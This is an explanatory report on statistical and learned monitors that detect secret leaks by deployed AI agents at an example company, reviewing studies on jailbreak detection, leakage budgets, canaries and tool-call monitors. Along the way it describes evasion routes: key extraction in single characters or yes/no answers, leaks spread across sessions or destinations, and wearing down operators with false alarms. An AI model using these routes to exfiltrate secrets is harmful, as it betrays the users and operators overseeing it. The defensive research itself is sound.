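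*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical CUSUM methods are impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI, because they assume that the distribution of normal data is known or has a simple form. This objection is weaker for a daily count of matches, which is far simpler than the text it comes from, but it still partly applies because bursts and weekly cycles complicate the count's distribution.

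One way round it is to set the limit from past records instead of a formula. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does this for sunspot counts, using a method called the block bootstrap. Applied to Larkfield, it would work like this:

1. Cut the records of normal past days into blocks of consecutive days.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repetition, and join them into long artificial histories.
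3. Run the CUSUM on these histories and measure the average time between alarms, all of which are false.
4. Raise the limit if the alarms come too often, lower it if they come too rarely, and repeat.

Because each block keeps its days in their original order, the artificial histories preserve bursts that last several days. If the blocks are whole weeks, the histories also preserve the weekly cycle. The method needs plenty of clean records, and it can't reproduce a pattern that never occurred in them.

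### Changes in the baseline

Even a carefully measured baseline goes out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists ways a deployed model's behaviour can drift. Users may ask different things, and the company may change the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves, or its refusal policy. Any of these could change the match rate without a leak. For example, a new model might quote booking references more often.

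Suppose an update raises Larkfield's average from 4 to 6 false matches a day. The daily limit would now give a false alarm about every 23 days, and the CUSUM would keep rising because 6 is above the reference value. Larkfield would need a new baseline, but if the update also causes the agents to leak, a baseline measured afterward would include the leaks. It would be safer to run the old and new versions on the same sample of past requests, scan the outputs, and have somebody read the extra matches before accepting the higher average.

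A baseline that updates itself, such as the average of the last 30 days, adjusts to harmless changes, but it also adjusts to any leak that grows slowly enough. Larkfield could let the baseline fall automatically but require a person to approve any increase.

If Larkfield starts a new agent for each booking and shuts it down ten minutes later, that agent has no history to use as a baseline. Larkfield can instead compare it with earlier agents in the same role, in this case other booking agents.

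The history doesn't always have to be long. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control that is New, Nonparametric, Simple* (2019) describes charts that use only the rank of each new observation among the earlier ones. A single record high isn't very surprising when there are few earlier values, so such a chart needs at least 370 past observations before one new value can pass a three-sigma limit. With a CUSUM, a run of high values can pass the limit after only 7, though reliable detection would take more.

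### Many charts with few matches

Charts for each agent, channel and destination make it easier to find the source of a leak, but every chart adds false alarms. If Larkfield runs 200 charts and each has a false alarm every 352 days, Larkfield will get one about every two days. To reduce that to one every 352 days overall, each chart could have a false alarm only once in 70,400 days. For a chart with a baseline of 4 matches a day, that means raising the alarm threshold from 11 to 16.

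Larkfield's charts would also have baselines much lower than 4 matches a day. If its four false matches a day are spread evenly over 200 charts, each chart averages one match every 50 days, or 0.02 a day. The three-sigma formula then gives a limit of 0.44, so any match would raise an alarm.

For rare events, quality engineers often measure the time between events instead of counting them. Larkfield could raise an alarm when two matches on the same chart come less than 24 hours apart. Chance alone would trigger this alarm about once every 13 days across all 200 charts. The alarm would also catch two matches on either side of midnight, which a daily count would put on separate days.

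Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, explain that a chart that uses only the latest gap between events detects small and moderate changes poorly. They developed a CUSUM for pairs of related events, such as the failures of two components on a circuit board, which updates as soon as either event occurs. In nearly all their simulations, it outperformed an earlier chart that used only the latest observation. A CUSUM of the gaps between matches could similarly help Larkfield detect an agent whose matches now come every ten days instead of every fifty.

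### Tests on conversations

No published study appears to track the rate of sensitive-pattern matches in the outputs of deployed agents. The nearest evidence comes from studies that use a CUSUM to detect other problems in AI systems.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM to detect jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to do something it should refuse. It focuses on attacks that spread the persuasion over several turns, so that each message looks fairly innocent. At each turn, a small network reads the model's internal activity and produces a risk score. The system converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to the CUSUM. If the sum is high but still below the limit, the system also simulates how the conversation might continue with a hostile user and with a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the two differ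 enough.

On three collections of attacks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. The system also raised false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Yan and colleagues then removed the CUSUM and repeated the test on the largest collection:

| | With CUSUM | Without CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations with a false alarm | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| Attacks detected | 88.7% | 93.8% |
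| Average warning before the model complied | 1.11 turns | 1.49 turns |

Accumulating the evidence greatly reduced false alarms, but the system missed more attacks and gave less warning. Even the lower rate would be hard to manage at a busy company, since 1,000 harmless conversations a day would produce 79 false alarms. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which makes the test harder in one respect but doesn't make the conversations representative of ordinary use. A company that uses a provider's model normally can't read the model's internal activity, but it can always count matches in the outputs.

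Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had less success with long conversations. Three models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, with one question per turn, on tasks such as tracking a budget or a warehouse's stock. The difficulty stayed constant in some conversations and changed at known points in others, and the detectors were supposed to detect these changes.

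When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never got harder. These conversations were meant to define normal behaviour, but they deteriorated from the start and so gave no stable baseline. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target. The other measures, such as answer consistency, detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

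Şenol avoided the collapse in a second set of conversations by giving the models a correct summary of the task at each turn. A CUSUM on accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. That version could not raise an alarm before turn 40, so Şenol tried a CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its baseline. It detected 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, with no false alarms in 12 stable conversations. With the same settings, it detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable conversations. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which a company rarely has for live conversations.

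Much of the difficulty came from having so little data in one conversation. In Şenol's simulations, a single conversation was enough for reliable detection only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. With 6 conversations combined, a fall of 20 points was enough, and with 18, a fall of 10. Larkfield could also combine data from its agents to detect a small rise in matches that affects all of them, for instance after a faulty update. But if only one agent is leaking, combining its data with that of 199 others mostly adds their false matches, so it is worth having both a combined chart and a separate one for each agent.

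### Tests on agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) is the closest work to monitoring agents as they run. Dubey recorded 2,823 runs of agents attempting a task, many with deliberate faults such as a tool that returned corrupted data. Dubey's monitor learns from successful runs to predict an agent's next step from its earlier ones, using a numerical summary of the text, the model's confidence in its words, and details of each action. It then feeds the size of the prediction error into a CUSUM.

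Dubey recorded the highest value the CUSUM reached in each successful run, then set the limit so that only a small share of those values, typically 5%, exceeded it. This controls the number of false alarms per run instead of the time between them, which seems sensible for agents that exist for one task. The same method could work for match counts.

Across nine sets of runs, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of cases in which the agent repeated itself in a loop, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Dubey also compared the monitor with simple checks, such as recalculating a total from the data the agent had received. The checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 successful runs. Larkfield therefore has a reason to prefer an exact check where one exists, such as comparing outputs with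 its list of known secrets.

With a baseline learned from Qwen 2.5, Dubey's monitor did little better than chance at distinguishing failed runs of Llama 3.1 from successful ones (AUROC 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and it raised false alarms in 75% of the successful runs. Recalibrating the monitor on Llama 3.1's own runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. Match rates are simpler than the features Dubey used and might transfer better between models, but Larkfield has little reason to assume so when it changes models.

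Dubey's results also show that a CUSUM needs time to accumulate evidence. On a benchmark from another project, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures. In 61% of the failed runs, the agent stopped within three steps of the fault, and the monitor caught none of them. It caught 51% of the failures in which the agent continued for at least nine steps, but few runs lasted that long. An agent that sends a key in a single message completes the leak before a CUSUM can accumulate evidence.

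Larkfield could test its own charts by adding invented leaks to past match counts and recording how long each chart takes to raise an alarm. It should also run the charts on a fair number of stretches of history without added leaks. Şenol calculates that a monitor that raises no false alarms in 12 such stretches could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 22% per stretch.

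## Counting how much has leaked across a session

A CUSUM can miss a slow leak because it discards amounts below its reference value. A leakage budget counts even these small amounts toward a cap on the total information about a secret that may leave within a session or to one destination.

### A key that leaves in pieces

Suppose one of Larkfield's agents has a random 20-character base64 key. Each character has 64 possible values, or 6 bits, so the key contains 120 bits. Unlike the key's string entropy, this figure is based on the number of possible keys.

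If an attacker gets the agent to put one character of the key in each of 20 replies, the scanner won't detect the leak, and the match rate will stay at its baseline. No format rule matches a single character, known-value matching in eight-character pieces needs eight consecutive characters of the key, and a single character has a string entropy of zero.

The attacker can also stop early and guess the rest. If the service that issued the key lets somebody try 100 keys a second, guessing would take this long:

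| Characters leaked | Bits leaked | Keys still possible | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | over 300 million years |
| 15 | 90 | about 1.1 billion | about 124 days |
| 18 | 108 | 4,096 | 41 seconds |

The budget therefore has to be well below 120 bits, and how far below depends on the secret. A budget of 10 bits would protect this key, but a four-digit PIN holds only 13.3 bits, so an attacker who learned 10 of them would have about ten PINs left to try.

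### Measuring leaked information

An agent can reveal a secret without sending any of its characters. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who asks a model to answer 0 if the first digit of a secret code is even and 1 if it is odd. If the digits are random, the answer reveals one bit. With similar questions, an attacker could get Larkfield's key in 120 answers, each a single 0 or 1.

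Mutual information measures both kinds of leak. It is how much, on average, seeing the agent's output reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. A booking reference may have high string entropy, but its mutual information with the payment key is zero, because seeing it doesn't help anyone guess the key.

To get the total for a conversation, the monitor adds up what each turn reveals beyond the earlier ones. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this rule, called the chain rule, to work out how many questions an attacker needs. The budget condition is then:

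```
I(Y1; S) + I(Y2; S | Y1) + … + I(YT; S | Y1, …, YT−1) ≤ B
```

S is the secret, Y1 to YT are the agent's outputs, and B is the budget. The vertical bar means "given", so if the agent sends the same character twice, the second copy adds nothing.

Limiting how much each reply reveals also makes an attack take more replies. Under one of Kaneko and Baldwin's bounds, an attacker who gets at most one bit per reply needs at least 107 replies for a 90% chance of recovering a 120-bit key.

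### A running score for conversations

Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a monitor around this condition in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. Their version also treats the user's messages as known, since a reply of "yes" reveals little to someone who doesn't know the question.

Calculating the mutual information exactly is impractical, because it would require knowing how likely each reply was under every possible secret. Chauhan and Revankar's monitor, NIMBUS, estimates it with a small neural network called a critic. The critic sees the reply, the conversation so far, the real secret and 16 decoys, and gives each candidate a score for how well it fits the reply. The system converts these scores into probabilities. If p is the probability that the critic gives the real secret, the estimated leak is:

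```
leak = log2 17 + log2 p
```

| Probability given to the real secret | Estimated leak in bits |
|---|---|
| 1/17 (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 1/4 | 2.09 |
| 1/2 | 3.09 |
| 1 (certain) | 4.09 |

The score for one turn can't exceed 4.09 bits, even if the agent sends the whole 120-bit key. Adding decoys raises this limit slowly. Scoring one random base64 character at its full 6 bits would take 63 decoys, and scoring the key at its full 120 bits would take about 2^120.

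NIMBUS adds up the scores, removes the most revealing words from a reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%. Chauhan and Revankar set the budget at 10 bits, so NIMBUS first intervenes at 9. Two turns can add at most 8.17 bits, so an agent could send a complete key in each of its first two replies without triggering a response. Chauhan and Revankar leave large leaks like these to other parts of their system.

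The score was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. The agent leaked a little in four to eight turns of each conversation, 6.1 on average.

| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks | Turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | 0% | 0% | – |
| Llama Guard, a model that checks messages for policy violations | 12% | 4% | 18 |
| Canary detector | 6% | 0% | – |
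| NIMBUS | 90% | 0% | 9 |

NIMBUS did much better than the other methods, but those methods judge each turn separately, so they were unlikely to do well on leaks designed to be small. Chauhan and Revankar call the results preliminary because the test is small and they built it themselves. NIMBUS detected leaks in 45 of 50 conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96% for its true detection rate. In the five it missed, the leaks came early and the session ended before the total reached the threshold.

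The 0% false-block rate doesn't cover long harmless conversations, because the study didn't test any. All 50 conversations contained leaks, and the separate harmless set consisted of 1,000 single prompts. If the critic overestimated the leak in every reply by 0.1 bits, a harmless conversation would use up a 10-bit budget after 100 replies. A CUSUM avoids this by subtracting a small allowance from each reply's estimate, but it also misses leaks that stay below that allowance.

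The score can also understate how much the agent has leaked, because the critic's method gives a lower bound on mutual information. Chauhan and Revankar therefore call it a practical signal and do not claim that it enforces a hard limit.

Slow leaks may be fairly rare unless an attacker arranges them. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, recorded 970 runs of up to 20 turns in which agents worked together on scripted tasks without being told to split up a secret. Of 339 first disclosures of a protected value, 211 (62%) came in the second or third turn and only 66 came after the tenth. Agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of turns that requested confirmation, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind.

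Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether combining what two agents had seen could reveal a value that neither had seen. They found no confirmed case in 172,949 pairs. Accidental leaks therefore seem more likely to happen early and expose the whole value at once.

### Canaries

Canaries, the fake credentials planted to expose leaks, are older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026), a study of how to generate convincing fakes, traces the idea to Spitzner, who described fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later proposed honeywords, which are fake password hashes stored in a password database. An attempt to use one reveals that the database was stolen.

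Larkfield can detect a leaked canary by scanning outputs for the exact string, as it does for real secrets, or by using a canary that sends an alert when somebody tries to use it. SANS Internet Storm Center describes one such canary, an Amazon access key from a family of free tools called Canarytokens. This alert still works if the agent encodes the key or sends it one character at a time, as long as the attacker reconstructs the key and tries it. But by then the attacker may have real secrets too.

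*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends placing canaries among the credentials and settings that intruders look for, including the entries that connect an agent to its tools. If the agent can see m real credentials and k canaries, and an attacker takes one at random, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as:

```
k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
```

β is the chance that the scanner misses a leaked canary. With two real credentials, eight canaries and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. If Larkfield keeps its real keys out of the text the agent sees, m is 0 and any credential the agent copies from that text is a canary. But if the surrounding text shows which key charges the cards, an attacker can ask for that one, and the chance of detection may fall to zero.

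An attacker may also recognise canaries that look artificial. Chauhan and Revankar generated theirs from counts of which characters follow which in real credentials of the same format. To protect the real credentials, they added random noise to the counts, which limited how much any one credential could influence the fakes. They also tested whether the fakes looked genuine, using entropy checks, format checks and a neural network trained to spot fakes.

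Their canary detector needs a threshold for how closely an output must resemble a canary to be flagged. They set it with conformal calibration, which chooses the threshold from the detector's scores on harmless outputs, much as Dubey chose a CUSUM limit from successful runs. The calibration works only if later outputs resemble the ones used for it. On a small set of scenarios, the detector had perfect precision and recall with and without calibration, so the main benefit was avoiding manual tuning.

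A canary alert is much stronger evidence than a format match, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send the string. The agent could still cause a false alarm by trying to use a canary credential while doing its job. Chauhan and Revankar avoid this by having the tools take real credentials from a separate store.

### Probes of the model's activations

The third part of Chauhan and Revankar's system, called CIFT, tries to detect a leak before the model has written anything. Each layer of a language model produces numbers called activations as it processes text. CIFT reads them from the last quarter of the layers, at the end of the prompt, where they can reflect both the secret and the request. Activations at the secret itself can't reflect a request that comes later, because the model processes text in order.

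For each layer, CIFT measures how far the model's activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts. A small neural network uses these distances to predict whether the model is about to reveal a credential. This can work even when the attacker asks for an encoded copy, because CIFT doesn't depend on the output text.

On prompts held out from training, CIFT detected credential requests almost perfectly with Qwen 7B (AUROC 0.998, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts). The best method that read the output text had an AUROC of 0.90 and false alarms on 9% of harmless prompts. However, Chauhan and Revankar knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they warn that results this good need independent replication. They also did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. At Larkfield, a 1.5% false-alarm rate would mean about 150 false alarms a day.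 Larkfield would also have to host the model to read its activations.

### The components on single messages

Chauhan and Revankar also compared the components on single-turn attacks from four public collections of prompt injections:

| System | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary text detector | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Output sanitizer | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
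| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Canaries and input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Canaries and NIMBUS | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| CIFT alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| All three components | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

CIFT accounts for most of the detections, and adding the other two components raises the detection rate by only six percentage points. The canary detector alone detected 30% of attacks, while canaries and NIMBUS together detected 71%. This increase is harder to explain, because NIMBUS can't score more than 4.09 bits on one message and so should never intervene with a budget of 10. A smaller budget or a more sensitive canary detector could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

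The tests also left out tool arguments, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. At Larkfield, the monitor would miss anything leaked through a web search or a booking form. Chauhan and Revankar suggest applying the same canary checks and leakage scores to tool arguments before the agent sends them.

### Leaks across several sessions

NIMBUS starts counting from zero in each conversation, so an attacker can leak a few bits, close the session and start another. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested how well language models detect attacks spread over several sessions. One detector judged each session separately, and another read the full record of all sessions at once. Both lost about half their recall between the first set of scenarios and a second set with attacks that no single session would reveal.

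The full record fitted easily into the model's input, so missing text did not cause the problem. Of the detectors, only the third, which kept just the 50 most suspicious fragments, maintained its recall. Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, presents this as a first look, with 54 scenarios in each set, one model family (Claude) and unoptimised prompts.

A leakage score is easier to carry over than a conversation because it is a single number. Larkfield could store a total for each secret, add to it in every session, and replace the secret when the total gets too high. The count for the new secret can then start at zero. Larkfield should count leaks to all users together, because an attacker can open several accounts.

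### A budget for each destination

A company can also set a budget for each destination. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that does this with a capacity ledger. The monitor targets covert channels, in which ordinary-looking text, images, sound or message traffic carries hidden data. Metere has a commercial interest in the results because Metere's company, Enclawed, includes the monitor in a product. Metere (2026) describes the product in *enclawed* as a hardened version of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant.

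The ledger gives each destination a balance of bits that refills at a set rate. When the agent sends a suspicious message, the monitor estimates the most information the message could hold and subtracts that from the balance. For a base64 block of n characters, it subtracts up to 6n bits. Once the balance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

Suppose Larkfield allows each destination 400 bits, refills the balance by 10 bits an hour, and holds any message that costs more than the balance. A hijacked agent tries to send three customers' addresses, an hour apart, each encoded as 28 base64 characters. Each costs 6 × 28 = 168 bits:

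| Time | Balance before | Result | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 400 | Sent | 232 |
| 10:00 | 242 | Sent | 74 |
| 11:00 | 84 | Held | 84 |

The third message has to wait until about 7:24 in the evening, when the balance reaches 168.

Because the balance refills, the ledger limits the long-term rate of a leak but not its total size. At 240 bits a day, an agent would need about 91 years to send a one-megabyte customer file in base64, but it could send two 120-bit keys every day. The ledger is therefore much better at stopping bulk theft than at protecting a single key. It would probably also miss a key sent one character at a time, since a single character is unlikely to look suspicious enough to reduce the balance.

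Unlike NIMBUS, the ledger works without access to the secret, and it is designed to overestimate the leak. This is safer, but harmless data also uses up the balance. A 50-kilobyte itinerary sent as base64 text would use about 400,000 bits, a thousand times Larkfield's limit. Metere acknowledges this problem and recommends first running the entropy scanner in an audit mode, where it records the action it would have taken but doesn't stop anything.

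In Metere's tests, the monitor's default audit mode flagged every base64 message but let all the data through. With every defence switched on, none of the data got through. The tests included only 20 trials of each kind and did not measure how many ordinary messages the full defences would hold up.

Starting a new conversation doesn't reset the balance, because the ledger keeps a separate balance for each destination. But an attacker who controls 50 web addresses has 50 balances to use. Larkfield could give its regular airlines and hotels their own balances and make all unfamiliar destinations share one.

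## Combining the signals and deciding what to do

Larkfield can now watch for leaks with patterns, entropy, match rates and leakage budgets. All of these raise false alarms, so Larkfield has to decide how to combine them and how to respond to an alarm. Both decisions depend on how likely an alarm is to be right.

### The base rate

Most of the pattern scanner's alarms are false because leaks are rare. Ignoring this rarity is called the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson (1999) applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day, and about two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100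 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are right.

The share of alarms that are right is:

```
b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

One in 100,000 messages at Larkfield leaks something. Larkfield's pattern scanner has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.0004, so about 2.2% of its alarms are correct. Perfect recall would raise this only to 2.4%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 4.3%. For half the alarms to be correct, Larkfield would have to cut its false alarms from four a day to one every 11 days.

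People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. The journal version of the study, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), found no experiments on this in computer security, but drew on research in power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Axelsson also mentions old security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could try something similar at Larkfield by having the agent print harmless key-like strings for a few weeks before the theft.

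### Adding a second signal

Suppose Larkfield adds an entropy check that flags 60% of leaks and 2% of harmless messages. It is easiest to see the effect by working with odds, which here are the number of leaks for each harmless message. Each signal that fires multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the rate at which it flags leaks divided by the rate at which it flags harmless messages:

```
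Pattern match:   0.9 / 0.0004 = 2,250
High entropy:    0.6 / 0.02   = 30
```

The odds start at about 1 to 100,000. A pattern match raises them to 0.0225, a probability of 2.2%. If the string also has high entropy, the odds rise to 0.675, or 40%.

This second step assumes that the two signals err independently, so that a harmless message that matches a pattern is no more likely than any other harmless message to have high entropy. That is doubtful, because false matches are often commit hashes and computer-generated names, which have high entropy. If half of the pattern scanner's false matches have high entropy, the entropy check's likelihood ratio for matched messages is only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The probability then rises from 2.2% to just 2.6%, and Larkfield loses 40% of the leaks that the pattern scanner had found.

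So the entropy check's 2% false-positive rate on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how much the check will help. Larkfield needs to know how often the check fires on the pattern scanner's false matches, and can measure this by running it on the roughly 400 false matches from the last 100 days.

A signal that uses different evidence, such as the recipient, is more likely to err on different messages. A booking reference can look like a passport number and have high entropy, but it usually goes to an airline that Larkfield deals with every day. If 80% of leaks go to a new destination but only 5% of false matches do, the likelihood ratio is 16, and a match sent to a new destination has about a 26% chance of being a leak.

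### Ways to combine signals

The table compares alarm rules over 100 days. In that time, Larkfield's agents send a million messages, 10 of which leak data. "Overlapping errors" means that half of the pattern scanner's false matches have high entropy.

| Alarm when | Leaks caught | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern matches | 9 | 400 | 400 |
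| Entropy is high | 6 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Either signal fires | 9.6 | about 20,400 | 20,200 |
| Both signals fire | 5.4 | 8 | 200 |

The figures for leaks caught hold only if the signals miss leaks independently, which is also doubtful because both tend to miss passwords made of ordinary words. Without independence, requiring both signals could catch 5 to 6 leaks, and accepting either could catch 9 to 10.

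Raising an alert when either signal fires gives the best recall, but it also brings in nearly every false alarm from the noisier signal. With this rule, Larkfield would get about 20,000 extra false alarms and catch less than one extra leak. The rule makes more sense when every signal has few false alarms, as with format rules and known-value matching, or the three components that Chauhan and Revankar combined.

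A weighted score allows for signals of different strength. Larkfield can take the base-2 logarithm of each likelihood ratio and add the results. A signal that doesn't fire also counts, usually as a negative number, because its silence makes a leak less likely. With the figures above, a pattern match is worth 11.1 points, high entropy 4.9 and a new destination 4.0. The deductions when they are absent are 3.3, 1.3 and 2.2. Some possible messages then score as follows, if all three signals err independently:

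| Message | Score | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern match, high entropy, new destination | 20.0 | 92% |
| Pattern match, low entropy, new destination | 13.8 | 13% |
| Pattern match, high entropy, known destination | 13.8 | 12% |
| No pattern match, high entropy, new destination | 5.6 | 0.05% |

A score would add little if Larkfield had only two yes-or-no signals, because any threshold would reduce it to a simpler rule, such as alarming on both signals or on any pattern match. A score also goes wrong when signals overlap, because it counts the same evidence twice. If half of the pattern scanner's false matches have high entropy, then high entropy should add only 0.3 points to a pattern match, not 4.9. Larkfield could estimate the weights from past messages, but ten leaks in 100 days are too few, so it would have to add invented leaks.

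The last option is to scan every message and then run a second check, which takes more compute, on those the scan flags. Suppose the second check is a language model that reads the conversation and the recipient's details, and that it confirms 90% of the leaks and 1% of the harmless messages it is given. If it checks only pattern matches, it reads about four messages a day, and over 100 days Larkfield catches 8.1 leaks with 4 false alarms. If it checks everything that either signal flags, it reads about 204 messages a day, and Larkfield catches 8.6 leaks with 204 false alarms. Both results assume, again, that the model is no more likely to misjudge messages the scan misjudged than other messages.

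### A two-stage monitor in practice

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor that combines rules with a language model's ratings. The monitor checks each action against the rules before the agent carries it out. Some rules look for a single action, such as a risky command, and others for a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When an action triggers a rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the action and the agent's recent history and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious rating or three suspicious ones, the monitor flags the run, blocks the action and shuts down the agent.

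The same model also wrote the rules and the audit instructions, revising them over five rounds to correct mistakes on 80 training runs. The test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe in some way, not necessarily because of a leak:

| | Model checks every action | Model checks only what the rules select |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
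| Model checks per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

The two-stage monitor uses far fewer tokens than the full check, but false alarms fell from 8 safe runs to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate validation set, the two-stage monitor flagged 24.2% of safe runs. The full check caught ten unsafe runs that the two-stage monitor missed. In five of them, the rules never selected the decisive action, and in the other five, the model reviewed that action but did not flag the run.

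The detection rate also depends on how the monitor handles refusals. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused to process a record with harmful content, and the monitor counted each refusal as a detection. Of its 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6%. Counting refusals as alarms is the cautious choice, but a refusal can have a trivial cause. In one case the safeguards blocked a task about taking screenshots because of the word "silently", and allowed the same request without it.

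Zhang and colleagues also simulated an outside attacker trying to get a vault key from a group of agents, which is much closer to Larkfield's problem. The two-stage monitor caught all ten attacks, raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs, and used 82% fewer tokens than checking every action. Ten harmless runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and none of them included legitimate uses of sensitive data, which Larkfield's agents handle routinely.

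### What a rate alarm adds

Larkfield should take each match more seriously after a rate alarm, whether the alarm comes from a daily limit or a CUSUM. In the earlier example, a day had 15 matches, 11 more than usual. If a leak caused the rise, each match that day has about a 73% chance of being leaked data, compared with 2.2% on an ordinary day. The leak rate that day would be about 1 message in 800 instead of 1 in 100,000.

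If a software update or a failing airline website caused the rise, almost none of the 15 matches are real, so Larkfield also has to consider how often its rate alarms turn out to be leaks. If one in five alarms is a leak, each match has about a 15% chance of being real. That is still about seven times the usual figure and could justify holding messages that Larkfield would normally let through.

The 15 matches caused the rate alarm, so Larkfield shouldn't also count them as separate evidence that the alarm is right. Their destinations can provide separate evidence, for instance if most of the 15 went to one new address.

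A rate alarm also makes weaker signals worth checking again. On an ordinary day, a message flagged only by the entropy check has a 0.03% chance of being a leak. If 1 in 800 messages is a leak, that chance rises to about 3.5%, so an investigator could reasonably review the 200 or so messages that the entropy check flagged that day.

### Monitors of tool use

Another kind of monitor examines which tools an agent calls and what data passes through them. It may help because it doesn't depend on the format of a leaked string.

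Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the text of tool calls improves attack detection. A neural network that used only the name of each tool, a fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its response had an AUROC of 0.640. The same type of network reached 0.917 when it used the text of the arguments and responses, and a simpler method that combines many decision trees reached 0.975.

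The main test set had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak kept the tasks used for training out of the test. With a random split instead, the AUROC of the detector that didn't use text rose from 0.640 to 0.898, apparently because it had learned which tools went with which task. A company that tests a monitor on the same tasks it trained on could likewise overestimate how well it works.

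The results with text may still be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detectors may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784. The neural network detected 86.9% of sessions where attackers changed both what the agent sent to a tool and the tools' responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 sessions where they changed just what the agent sent. Swapping the recipient of an otherwise normal email would be an attack of the second kind.

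Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined how well such detectors work when attacks are rare. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test material. They tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, and calculated what their precision would be at lower attack rates. A detector that used tool names and simple features of the agent's behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

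Precision also depended on what the harmless runs were like. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Larkfield's agents send passport numbers to outside companies as part of their job, so many of its sessions may well be closer to hard negatives.

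Unfamiliar tools caused a different problem. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of the tools at test time, as if the company had installed new ones:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
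| Tool names and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
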